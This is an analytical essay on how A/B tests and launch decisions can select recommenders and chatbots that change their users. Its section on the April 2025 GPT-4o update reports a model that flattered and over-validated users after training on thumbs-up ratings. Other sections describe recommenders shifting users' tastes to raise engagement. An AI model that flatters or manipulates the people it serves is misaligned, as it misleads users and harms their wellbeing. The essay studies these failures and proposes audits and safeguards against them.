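Surveys are the most familiar addition. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends judging recommenders by what people want when they think ahead, which platforms can learn by asking them or by observing actions that take deliberate effort. Companies already ask users whether individual posts were worth their time, and several have found that their predictions of the answers correlate with retention. Some of their other survey measures don't, which suggests that surveys provide some information that retention doesn't.

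Broader questions are harder to use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that changes to ranking usually move measures of well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after changing its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. It found no difference in general well-being between people who got the new ranking and those held out of it for six months. If the two groups were equally large, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a smaller average effect, or a large effect on a small group of vulnerable people.

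Surveys also can't correct for changed preferences, however large the sample. If a recommender has changed what someone likes, that person may sincerely rate the new feed highly.

Another approach is to ask how much people would need to be paid to give up the service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, did this with 53,083 Facebook users, some of whom had been randomly assigned to see no ads in an experiment running for nine years. The offers were real, so people had a reason to answer truthfully. Users who saw ads and users who didn't placed about the same value on Facebook. At Pandora, by contrast, ads clearly reduced use. The services differ too much for a direct comparison, but Facebook's experiment shows that a company can measure value separately from use. This doesn't fully solve the problem of habit, since someone who finds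 it hard to stop may also ask for a high price.

Behaviour after a treatment ends shows whether its effects last. When Spotify gave some users personalized podcast recommendations, they listened to more podcasts during the test. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that these large effects shrank quickly afterwards, and some disappeared. It also reports no lasting change in what people looked for on their own. Spotify briefly removed the row of recommended podcasts after the test, though, so people had fewer chances to act on any new interest. The result still suggests that a recommender can strongly affect what people do without having much lasting effect on them, so a rise in engagement during a test is poor evidence of changed tastes.

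A lasting effect could still reflect either satisfaction or habit, because people may return out of trust or compulsion. Offering both groups the same neutral feed would at least show whether the groups' tastes have diverged. If former users of B picked more sensational posts than former users of A from the same selection, B must have changed either its users' tastes or which users stayed. Including everyone assigned to each arm, or comparing people who had similar habits before the test, would help separate these explanations.

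Google's return to version A is close to such a test, but A is the company's current product and has shaped people too. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours accounts that post often. Showing randomly chosen posts from a fixed pool would treat both groups alike, although their choices would still depend on what is in the pool.

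## A documented launch decision: the April 2025 ChatGPT update

The best-documented case of an A/B test helping a company choose a version with an unwanted effect on users involves a chatbot, not a recommender. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default language model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Although a chatbot writes its own answers rather than picking from existing items, OpenAI chooses versions much as a recommender company does. Training produces candidates, and people then decide what to launch, partly on the results of an A/B test.

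### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's fullest explanation of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. For each update, engineers take a model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate its answers.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

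The company reviews a candidate in several ways before launch:

- Offline evaluations score it on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality.
- Experts inside the company spend time talking to it, which staff call a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations can block a launch, but at the time they dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might do.
- A small A/B test compares users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

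The offline scores were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI chose not to hold back an update with good metrics over a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

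After watching early use over the weekend, the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its review process and promised to give more weight to expert testers' judgement. In some cases, volunteers would try a version before its general release.

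### The New York Times report

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) connects the launch to retention. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

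OpenAI's post says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns," among other things, but it does not mention return visits in connection with this update. The claim that retention helped HH win therefore comes only from the four employees, whom the article does not name.

The two accounts also differ on how specific the warning was. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, some staff had identified the problem before the launch, and the managers gave more weight to the metrics. In OpenAI's version, the testers sensed a problem without naming it. In both accounts, the A/B results outweighed staff concerns.

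### What training did and what selection did

A user who enjoys a compliment may press thumbs-up on that answer, so the new reward could teach the model to flatter people whether or not they came back the next day. This incentive was already in the training reward and did not have to come from the outer loop.

Choosing among a handful of finished versions provides too little information to have taught the model to flatter. The model learned to do so in training, and the selection process then failed to reject it.

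Selection may also have favoured flattery. Neither account describes how flattering the losing candidates were. If they were all about as flattering as HH, launching any of them would have caused similar trouble. If HH flattered people more than the others did and won for that reason, the test made the outcome more likely.

### How the case fits the four conditions

The evidence is incomplete on all four conditions: that the candidates change users differently, that the test registers the difference, that the result stands out from noise, and that the trait carries over.

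Nobody has published a measurement of lasting change in the people who used HH. The version was available to everyone for only about four days, which left little time for new habits to form. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but do not attribute them to HH.

If the employees' account of return visits is right, the test detected that something about one day's conversation made people more likely to open ChatGPT on another day. This is a change in user state in the broad sense, but a better opinion of the product could explain it, and most successful improvements produce one. Separating a learned habit from immediate appeal would require a daily comparison group like Google's. OpenAI has not reported one or said how long the test lasted.

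It has not published the number of users in each arm or the size of the differences either. The word "standout" suggests a clear lead, but the winner's curse may have exaggerated it.

OpenAI withdrew HH before its traits could carry over to later models. But the version that replaced it, a March update known inside the company as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the launch that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. An unwanted trait can therefore survive even after people notice it, if the same model has improvements that the company wants to keep.

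### A failed filter, not accumulated pressure

The evidence that a filter failed is direct, and a single round of selection is enough to show it.

Two sycophantic versions in a row would be consistent with selection pressure accumulating over many rounds, as would the Times's report that a series of updates in early 2025 increased use of ChatGPT. But neither account explains why OpenAI chose GG, and training on similar rewards could have made both versions flattering even without selection.

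A better test would score each major GPT-4o update for sycophancy, along with the candidates rejected in its favour. If selection favoured sycophancy, the released updates should consistently score higher than the rejected candidates. Only OpenAI could run this test, because outsiders never had the rejected candidates. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, according to CBS News.

The case also doesn't show a system changing people's preferences for later gain. The users in the test may already have liked flattery, and there is no evidence that HH made them like it more. The new reward gave the model credit for users' approval of its answers, but no credit for making those users easier to please in future. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained almost immediately after the launch, though they may not have been typical.

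Longer-term metrics might not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But if the Times report is correct, the same version also did better on daily return, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. Measuring return visits for longer would help only if people tired of the flattery before the test ended.

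OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful. But in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may not have caused them.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to select on return visits after HH. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is evidence that the people who choose versions were still under pressure, but not that the pressure led to any particular launch.

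### A similar decision at Facebook

In an older case, Facebook rejected a version of its recommender because people came back less often. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments whose results Facebook engineers and data scientists posted internally in November 2020. The team had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. It then trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad, and moved those posts down the news feed.

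The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but it also lowered the number of times people opened Facebook, a metric called *sessions*. According to the team's written summary, which the New York Times reviewed, the fall in sessions was the one bad result, and it prompted the team to try a different approach. The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first version, but it didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

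In this case, the company's own record links the choice of version to a return-visit metric. The choice seems to have limited an improvement rather than made the feed worse, since the approved version still demoted the posts in question. The fall in sessions might also have been temporary, like the early losses from Facebook's quality terms. The summary doesn't show that either version changed anyone's tastes or habits. A Facebook spokesman told the Times that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

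### Why such records rarely become public

ChatGPT's flattery was obvious within a single conversation, so complaints spread quickly and OpenAI had to explain itself. Users would not notice a ranking change that made them 0.1% more likely to return. The cases that become public will therefore tend to be sudden failures, even if slow optimization pressure is more common.

Lawsuits could reveal slower effects, but the best-known disclosures from the social-media addiction cases of 2025 and 2026 contain no launch decision about a recommender as clear as Facebook's. The court record may still contain one. *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2026) reports that four companies handed over more than 6 million internal documents, and *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that many documents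 in the state cases against TikTok remain sealed or heavily redacted.

The closest disclosure is a sealed TikTok document that Businessweek describes. By early 2022, TikTok had given 90% of its US users an algorithm designed to break up repetitive runs of harmful videos. It kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old algorithm, partly to measure the effect on daily active users. But TikTok had already launched the safer version, and Businessweek reports no decision based on the result. TikTok's staff wrote the document only after journalists asked about a 16-year-old in the holdout who had died by suicide, and they marked it privileged and confidential. TikTok said the test was routine and that the company had since refined its methods.

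Other disclosures show a decision rule but not a decision based on it. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, report that TikTok's leaders set a limit on new screen-time tools, which could reduce time spent on the app by no more than 5%. The documents they discuss do not identify a tool that TikTok dropped for exceeding the limit. Chapman and Steinberg add that the litigation has so far revealed little about the risks of TikTok's recommender.

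A company may also reject an idea before testing it. A former Meta data scientist testified in 2026 that Instagram had refused to turn on a break reminder by default because it expected the change to lower its main metrics, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. Plaintiffs in another case allege that Meta blocked tests of safety features that it feared would hurt growth (RNZ, 2025). If they are right, the same concern for growth that would guide a decision after a test also prevented some tests.

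Even when a company's test results become public, the reason for its decision can remain unclear. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes a Meta project to hide the number of likes on posts. The change lowered engagement and revenue in tests but improved teenagers' well-being. Results for teenagers were similar on Facebook and Instagram, yet Meta dropped the project on Facebook and launched it on Instagram as an optional setting. Teenagers were a smaller part of Facebook's audience, and praise from policymakers, the press and academics also influenced the choice.

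Settlements keep further evidence out of open court. By August 2026, TikTok had settled all five personal-injury cases over social media addiction that were set for trial against it that year.

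## Tests and countermeasures that reach the selection step

Most proposals to keep recommenders from manipulating users change how a model learns. If the way a company chooses between versions also pushes the system toward manipulation, such a change helps only as long as later tests don't undo it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* separates four levels at which a platform can pursue a goal, which makes it easier to see where a countermeasure acts.

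| Level | What the platform tries to raise | Countermeasures at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Predicted clicks and other actions on each item | Myopic predictions, a penalty on predicted changes in users |
| Launch decision | Results of a test lasting one or two weeks | Survey results, limits on changes in users |
| Team goal | Results over 6 to 12 months, compared with a holdout | Holdouts that also measure changes in users |
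| Company goal | Daily active users, revenue | Public reporting of the goals |

The ranking formula combines the learner's predictions, and the other three levels belong to the outer loop. If a penalty in the formula lowers daily active users, the team that tunes the formula has a reason to shrink the penalty. Reassigning users between tests acts on the launch decision, as context swapping does in simulations, but it hides only effects that take longer than one test to appear.

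### Why a short-sighted learner is not enough

In their 2023 survey of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. Designers can remove an incentive by limiting what a system can do to people, or perhaps by heavily penalizing influence. They can hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on users.

Myopic training only hides the incentive. Anyone who compares the long-run results of several versions can still find it, as the boost in the sensational feed showed.

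Other remedies for the learner have similar limits. Kasirzadeh and Evans examined methods designed to stop a system from tampering with its own reward, and concluded that these methods don't adequately stop a recommender from changing its users.

### Estimating changes before launch

A company could instead check for changes in users when it chooses a version. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a candidate would change users' preferences before deployment. The company would compare the estimate with *safe shifts*, changes it has some reason to trust. They suggest two: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the change that would occur under a recommender that shows random items, which is a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

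The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can infer their preferences and how those preferences change.
2. Simulate the same users with the candidate. The candidate selects items, the model predicts each choice and the preferences that follow, and the cycle repeats.
3. Take the items that the simulated users chose, and calculate how much they would have valued those items if their preferences had followed the safe path instead.

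The distance from a safe shift is then:

D = Σₜ average of [value of item xₜ under the candidate's preferences − value of xₜ under the safe preferences]

D is large when people like what they get mainly because the recommender has changed them.

Nobody can observe real preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users expected future feeds to resemble the current one and drifted towards preferences that such feeds would satisfy. They also chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their preferences to either direction.

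The reinforcement-learning recommender drew users to one of these places, and the myopic one did so less strongly. Under random recommendations, users drifted towards the other. The researchers then retrained both recommenders with a penalized objective that gave equal weight to engagement, the value of the chosen items under users' initial preferences, and their value under the preferences users develop with random recommendations.

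| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random recommender's preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty worked well in training, since the penalized reinforcement-learning recommender stayed closest to the safe shifts. But a company that chose among the four recommenders by engagement would launch the unpenalized version, which has the lowest sum, and rank the safest one last. The estimate of preference shifts has to be part of the launch decision as well as the training.

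These figures use the simulation's true preferences, which a company would not have. The model that learned from records alone still ranked the penalized reinforcement-learning recommender above the unpenalized one, at 14.87 to 8.91, but it overestimated the unpenalized one, whose true sum was 6.33. Its data were also unusually helpful, because half of the records came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time. A platform's logs come mostly from feeds already tuned for engagement.

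Those logs also come from users whose preferences earlier versions of the recommender have already changed, so a forecast that starts from today's preferences would miss those changes. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second model to infer each user's initial preferences.

The safe-shift standard is also cautious. A 2023 survey by the same researchers notes that people's preferences can change without manipulation, and that a news recommender that updates someone's beliefs may be working as it should. A company that judged its recommender only by users' initial preferences would count that update as a fault.

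### Taking user state out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues proposed *path-specific objectives*, which score each action only by the effects that don't pass through a *delicate* part of the world. A delicate part is one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The designers name the delicate part, without anyone having to decide which preferences are good.

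The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns a reward of 1, and the short path earns 10 if the agent first pushes the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. With the path-specific score, the reward for pushing is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. A recommender scored this way could adapt to tastes that change on their own without being rewarded for changing them.

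In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues applied this idea to the score that population-based training used to rank recommenders, so it acted on the outer loop. A company would need to apply it to its launch metric. One candidate metric is the immediate effect that Google's search-ads team measures with its daily groups, Y(B, A) − Y(A, A), where the first letter is the version people see now and the second is the one they are used to. In the feed example, this effect is negative for a move from a share of 0.267 to 0.4. The company would therefore reject the move, even though it does better in an ordinary long test, and repeated tests would leave the feed at 0.267.

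This metric removes the reward for changing users, but it doesn't prevent every change. At a share of 0.267, the feed still makes people fonder of sensational items than they would be if it showed none. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, saying that their method is safe only if the influence that remains as a by-product is harmless.

The metric also has to measure behaviour on the day itself. If engineers used that day's clicks to predict retention over the next six months, selecting on that prediction would again reward changing users.

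More seriously, a daily group also doesn't capture welcome changes. Facebook's notification filter and YouTube's demotion of trashy videos both looked like losses until users had adjusted. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to count increased loyalty and ignore changed interests, which was possible in a simulation. On a real platform, loyalty gained in the first week leads to more visits, and those visits change interests in the second week. No random assignment can produce people with the loyalty that B creates and the interests that A creates. They note that experiments alone therefore can't identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one step.

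A practical compromise would be to run both tests and send a version to human reviewers when its whole gain comes from the learned effect. The reviewers would see both the boosted feed and the notification filter and have to find out what users had learned from each.

### A penalty's weight is also a setting

Suppose a company subtracts a penalty from each item's ranking score. The penalty is a weight times the predicted change in the user's tastes. In the paper on preference shifts, the corresponding weights are hyperparameters, which an outer loop tunes. The invented results below compare three weights in a four-week test. The last column subtracts 0.15 percentage points from each version's retention for every extra 0.010 standard deviations of taste change.

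| Penalty weight | Retention compared with current version | Change in tastes (standard deviations) | Retention after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (current) | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.10% | 0.020 | −0.05% |
| 0 | +0.20% | 0.035 | −0.18% |

A company that chooses by retention removes the penalty at once. It would also remove it gradually, through a series of tests that could each look like routine tuning. Suppose each test compares the penalty's current weight with one that is 0.1 higher or lower, chosen at random, and the company keeps whichever has better measured retention. If a reduction of 0.1 adds 0.02% to retention and the standard error is also 0.02%, the lower weight wins 84% of the time, and the penalty reaches zero after about 30 tests on average.

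In 2020, Facebook approved a weaker demotion of posts that users called bad for the world after a strong one reduced visits. Engagement can also limit a correction from the start. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes two filters that remove out-of-date items from a feed. The engineers tuned the filters to leave engagement unchanged, ruling out stronger settings that would have removed more stale items but reduced engagement. Even so, over two months, people with the filters dismissed 0.16% fewer items than a group without them.

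With the charge in the last column, the current weight wins, but the charge is also a setting. At 0.05 points instead of 0.15, removing the penalty would win again. If managers lower the charge whenever the company misses a growth target, the drift continues through changes to the charge instead of the weight. People whose results don't depend on retention therefore have to set the charge, and engineers must not be able to test alternatives to it.

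Companies can set a ranking weight by a single decision, but a later decision can remove it. Roose and colleagues report that a few days after the 2020 US election, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give Facebook's news quality scores more weight in the feed. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but an executive said it had always been meant to be temporary.

The charge also requires measuring users precisely. A simple survey would need about 157,000 answers per arm to detect a difference of 0.010 standard deviations with 80% power.

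### Replaying past launches

Nobody has published a direct test of whether a platform's launches favour versions that change users. A company could run one using its own records. Chou and colleagues replayed past Netflix tests to compare launch rules, and a similar replay could use change in users as the outcome.

The audit could measure learned behaviour as Google does, by comparing the two groups once both see the same version. Ordinary tests usually end with everyone on the same version anyway, whether new or old.

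The auditors would first collect every ranking test from a fixed period, including the rejected versions. For each version, they would measure the change in users relative to the old version at the same point after the test. They would then calculate:

gap = average change in users from launched versions − average change from rejected versions

Shuffling the launch decisions thousands of times among tests by the same team in the same quarter would show how large a gap chance alone could produce. If few shuffles give a gap as large as the real one, launched versions changed users more than would be expected by chance.

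The size of the gap depends on ρ, here the correlation between a version's true effects on the launch metric and on users. With τ and σ as before, and if the company launches every version with a positive result, the expected gap, in standard deviations of the versions' true effects on users, is:

expected gap = 1.6 × ρ × τ / √(τ² + σ²)

With ρ = 0.2 and τ = σ, the gap is 0.23. An audit that measured changes in users perfectly would need about 620 tests to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. It would need 1,230 tests if the measurement error were as large as the true differences between versions, and 6,200 if the error were three times as large.

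Surveys alone would probably be too noisy. If versions' true effects on a survey score had a standard deviation of 0.005, 10,000 answers per arm would leave an error almost three times that size. A measure computed from the logs of a million users per arm would have an error about 0.3 times as large as the true differences, and about 670 tests would be enough. A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year, a tenth of them on ranking, would reach that number within a year.

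The auditors would need these records:

- which users were in each arm, including the arms of rejected versions
- the metrics that decision-makers saw, the decision, and their reasons
- several weeks of behaviour after each test
- responses to a small random sample of posts that the platform shows to everyone, as a common test of taste

Several things other than selection could produce a gap. The most important is chance differences between arms, which can raise both retention and the apparent change in tastes even if the version did nothing. Chou and colleagues address this by picking each winner with some of the test's users and measuring the outcome with the rest. This method applies the written selection rule rather than the managers' actual decisions, so auditors should report both results. It also leaves fewer users for each step, so the audit needs more tests. Sigerson and colleagues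 describe checking the method by reshuffling users into fake arms, where there is no true effect and any gap is therefore an error in the method.

The version people see after the test can also bias the results. Users from successful tests get the new version, and users from failed tests return to the old one. As in the feed example, the same learned taste can count for more in the new version, so winning versions would seem to have changed people more. The random sample of posts avoids this problem because it is the same for everyone.

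An audit's results also depend on which tests it includes. Teams sometimes stop tests with extreme results early or add new changes to a long test while it runs, and short tests overrepresent the most active users. Auditors should therefore include every test, measure each after the same number of days, and weight the users to match the whole population.

Finally, a version may win by luck. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes an automated system for improving recommenders, identifies one form of this, the "KEEP ratchet", in which noise promotes a version, that version becomes the new baseline, and later progress against it can't be reproduced. Auditors could retest a sample of winners against the versions they replaced. But a replay of live tests would miss any selection that happened before them. The AutoLR system completed 1,586 evaluations, while the paper has launch records for only nine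 candidates that engineers selected.

Even a clear gap would not prove manipulation, because successful versions may change people by earning their trust. Auditors should choose separate measures of trust, taste and habit before they look at the data.

Outsiders can't run this audit unless the platform cooperates. Carroll and colleagues note in their survey that companies rarely grant such access, since the results could damage their reputation.

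### Vetoes and what they cost

A launch rule can also include conditions unrelated to its main metric. Netflix's researchers describe *guardrail metrics*, which block a launch if an important measure, such as app crashes or customer service calls, gets worse. In *AgentX*, software agents apply such limits, and when a test covers two platforms, they cannot keep a version that violates a limit on either one. A company could add a similar limit on how much a version changes its users, much as OpenAI now lets problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

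Survey answers are an obvious choice for such a limit. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop on non-engagement signals asked users about individual items, and some used the answers to train models that predict how other people would respond. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the prediction goes into the ranking formula, engineers will probably tune its weight for retention. A veto based on actual answers from users in each arm of the test avoids both problems, but it needs many more responses.

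A veto blocks some improvements. In the earlier example, τ and σ are both 0.1%, ρ is 0.2, and the company launches every version with a positive result. Suppose it also rejects the 10% of candidates with the largest measured change in users.

| Launch rule | Gain in metric per test | Average change in users per launch (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 0.028% | +0.11 |
| Veto, with measurement error equal to the true spread | 0.024% | −0.04 |
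| Veto, with measurement error three times the true spread | 0.025% | +0.05 |

If the company vetoes launches using the better measurement, it gives up about 15% of its gains and more than cancels the push on users. With the worse one, it gives up 12% and removes only about half of the push. Most of the loss comes from blocking launches at all, so better measurement lets the veto remove much more of the push for a slightly larger loss.

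Field evidence suggests that the effect of alternative rankings on engagement varies by platform and may even be positive. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternative rankings, including ones that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats or added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

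A company judging these rankings by active time would therefore have favoured the average alternative on X and rejected it on the other two platforms. Surveys would not have settled the choice either, because users also reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and only two of the five rankings reduced hostility significantly when Stray and colleagues analysed them separately. A company comparing two ordinary versions would usually be looking for a much smaller effect.

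The main weakness of vetoes is that they miss small effects. Suppose each launch moves users by 0.005 standard deviations and the survey has a standard error of 0.010. A guardrail that blocks only statistically significant changes would let 93% of these launches through. If the effects added up, 100 launches that passed would move users by half a standard deviation.

A single holdout from all the launches would reveal that total. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish the combined results. The institute's *Better Feeds Webinar Deck* (2025) adds that these experiments should run continuously and be open to independent audit. The results would reveal slow changes in users only if the platform measured both groups' tastes and well-being as well as their activity.

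The institute also wants platforms to disclose the weights in their ranking formulas and the metrics they use to assess product teams. Outsiders could then see from the weights whether a penalty has shrunk, and from the team metrics whether the people who can change the penalty gain from shrinking it.
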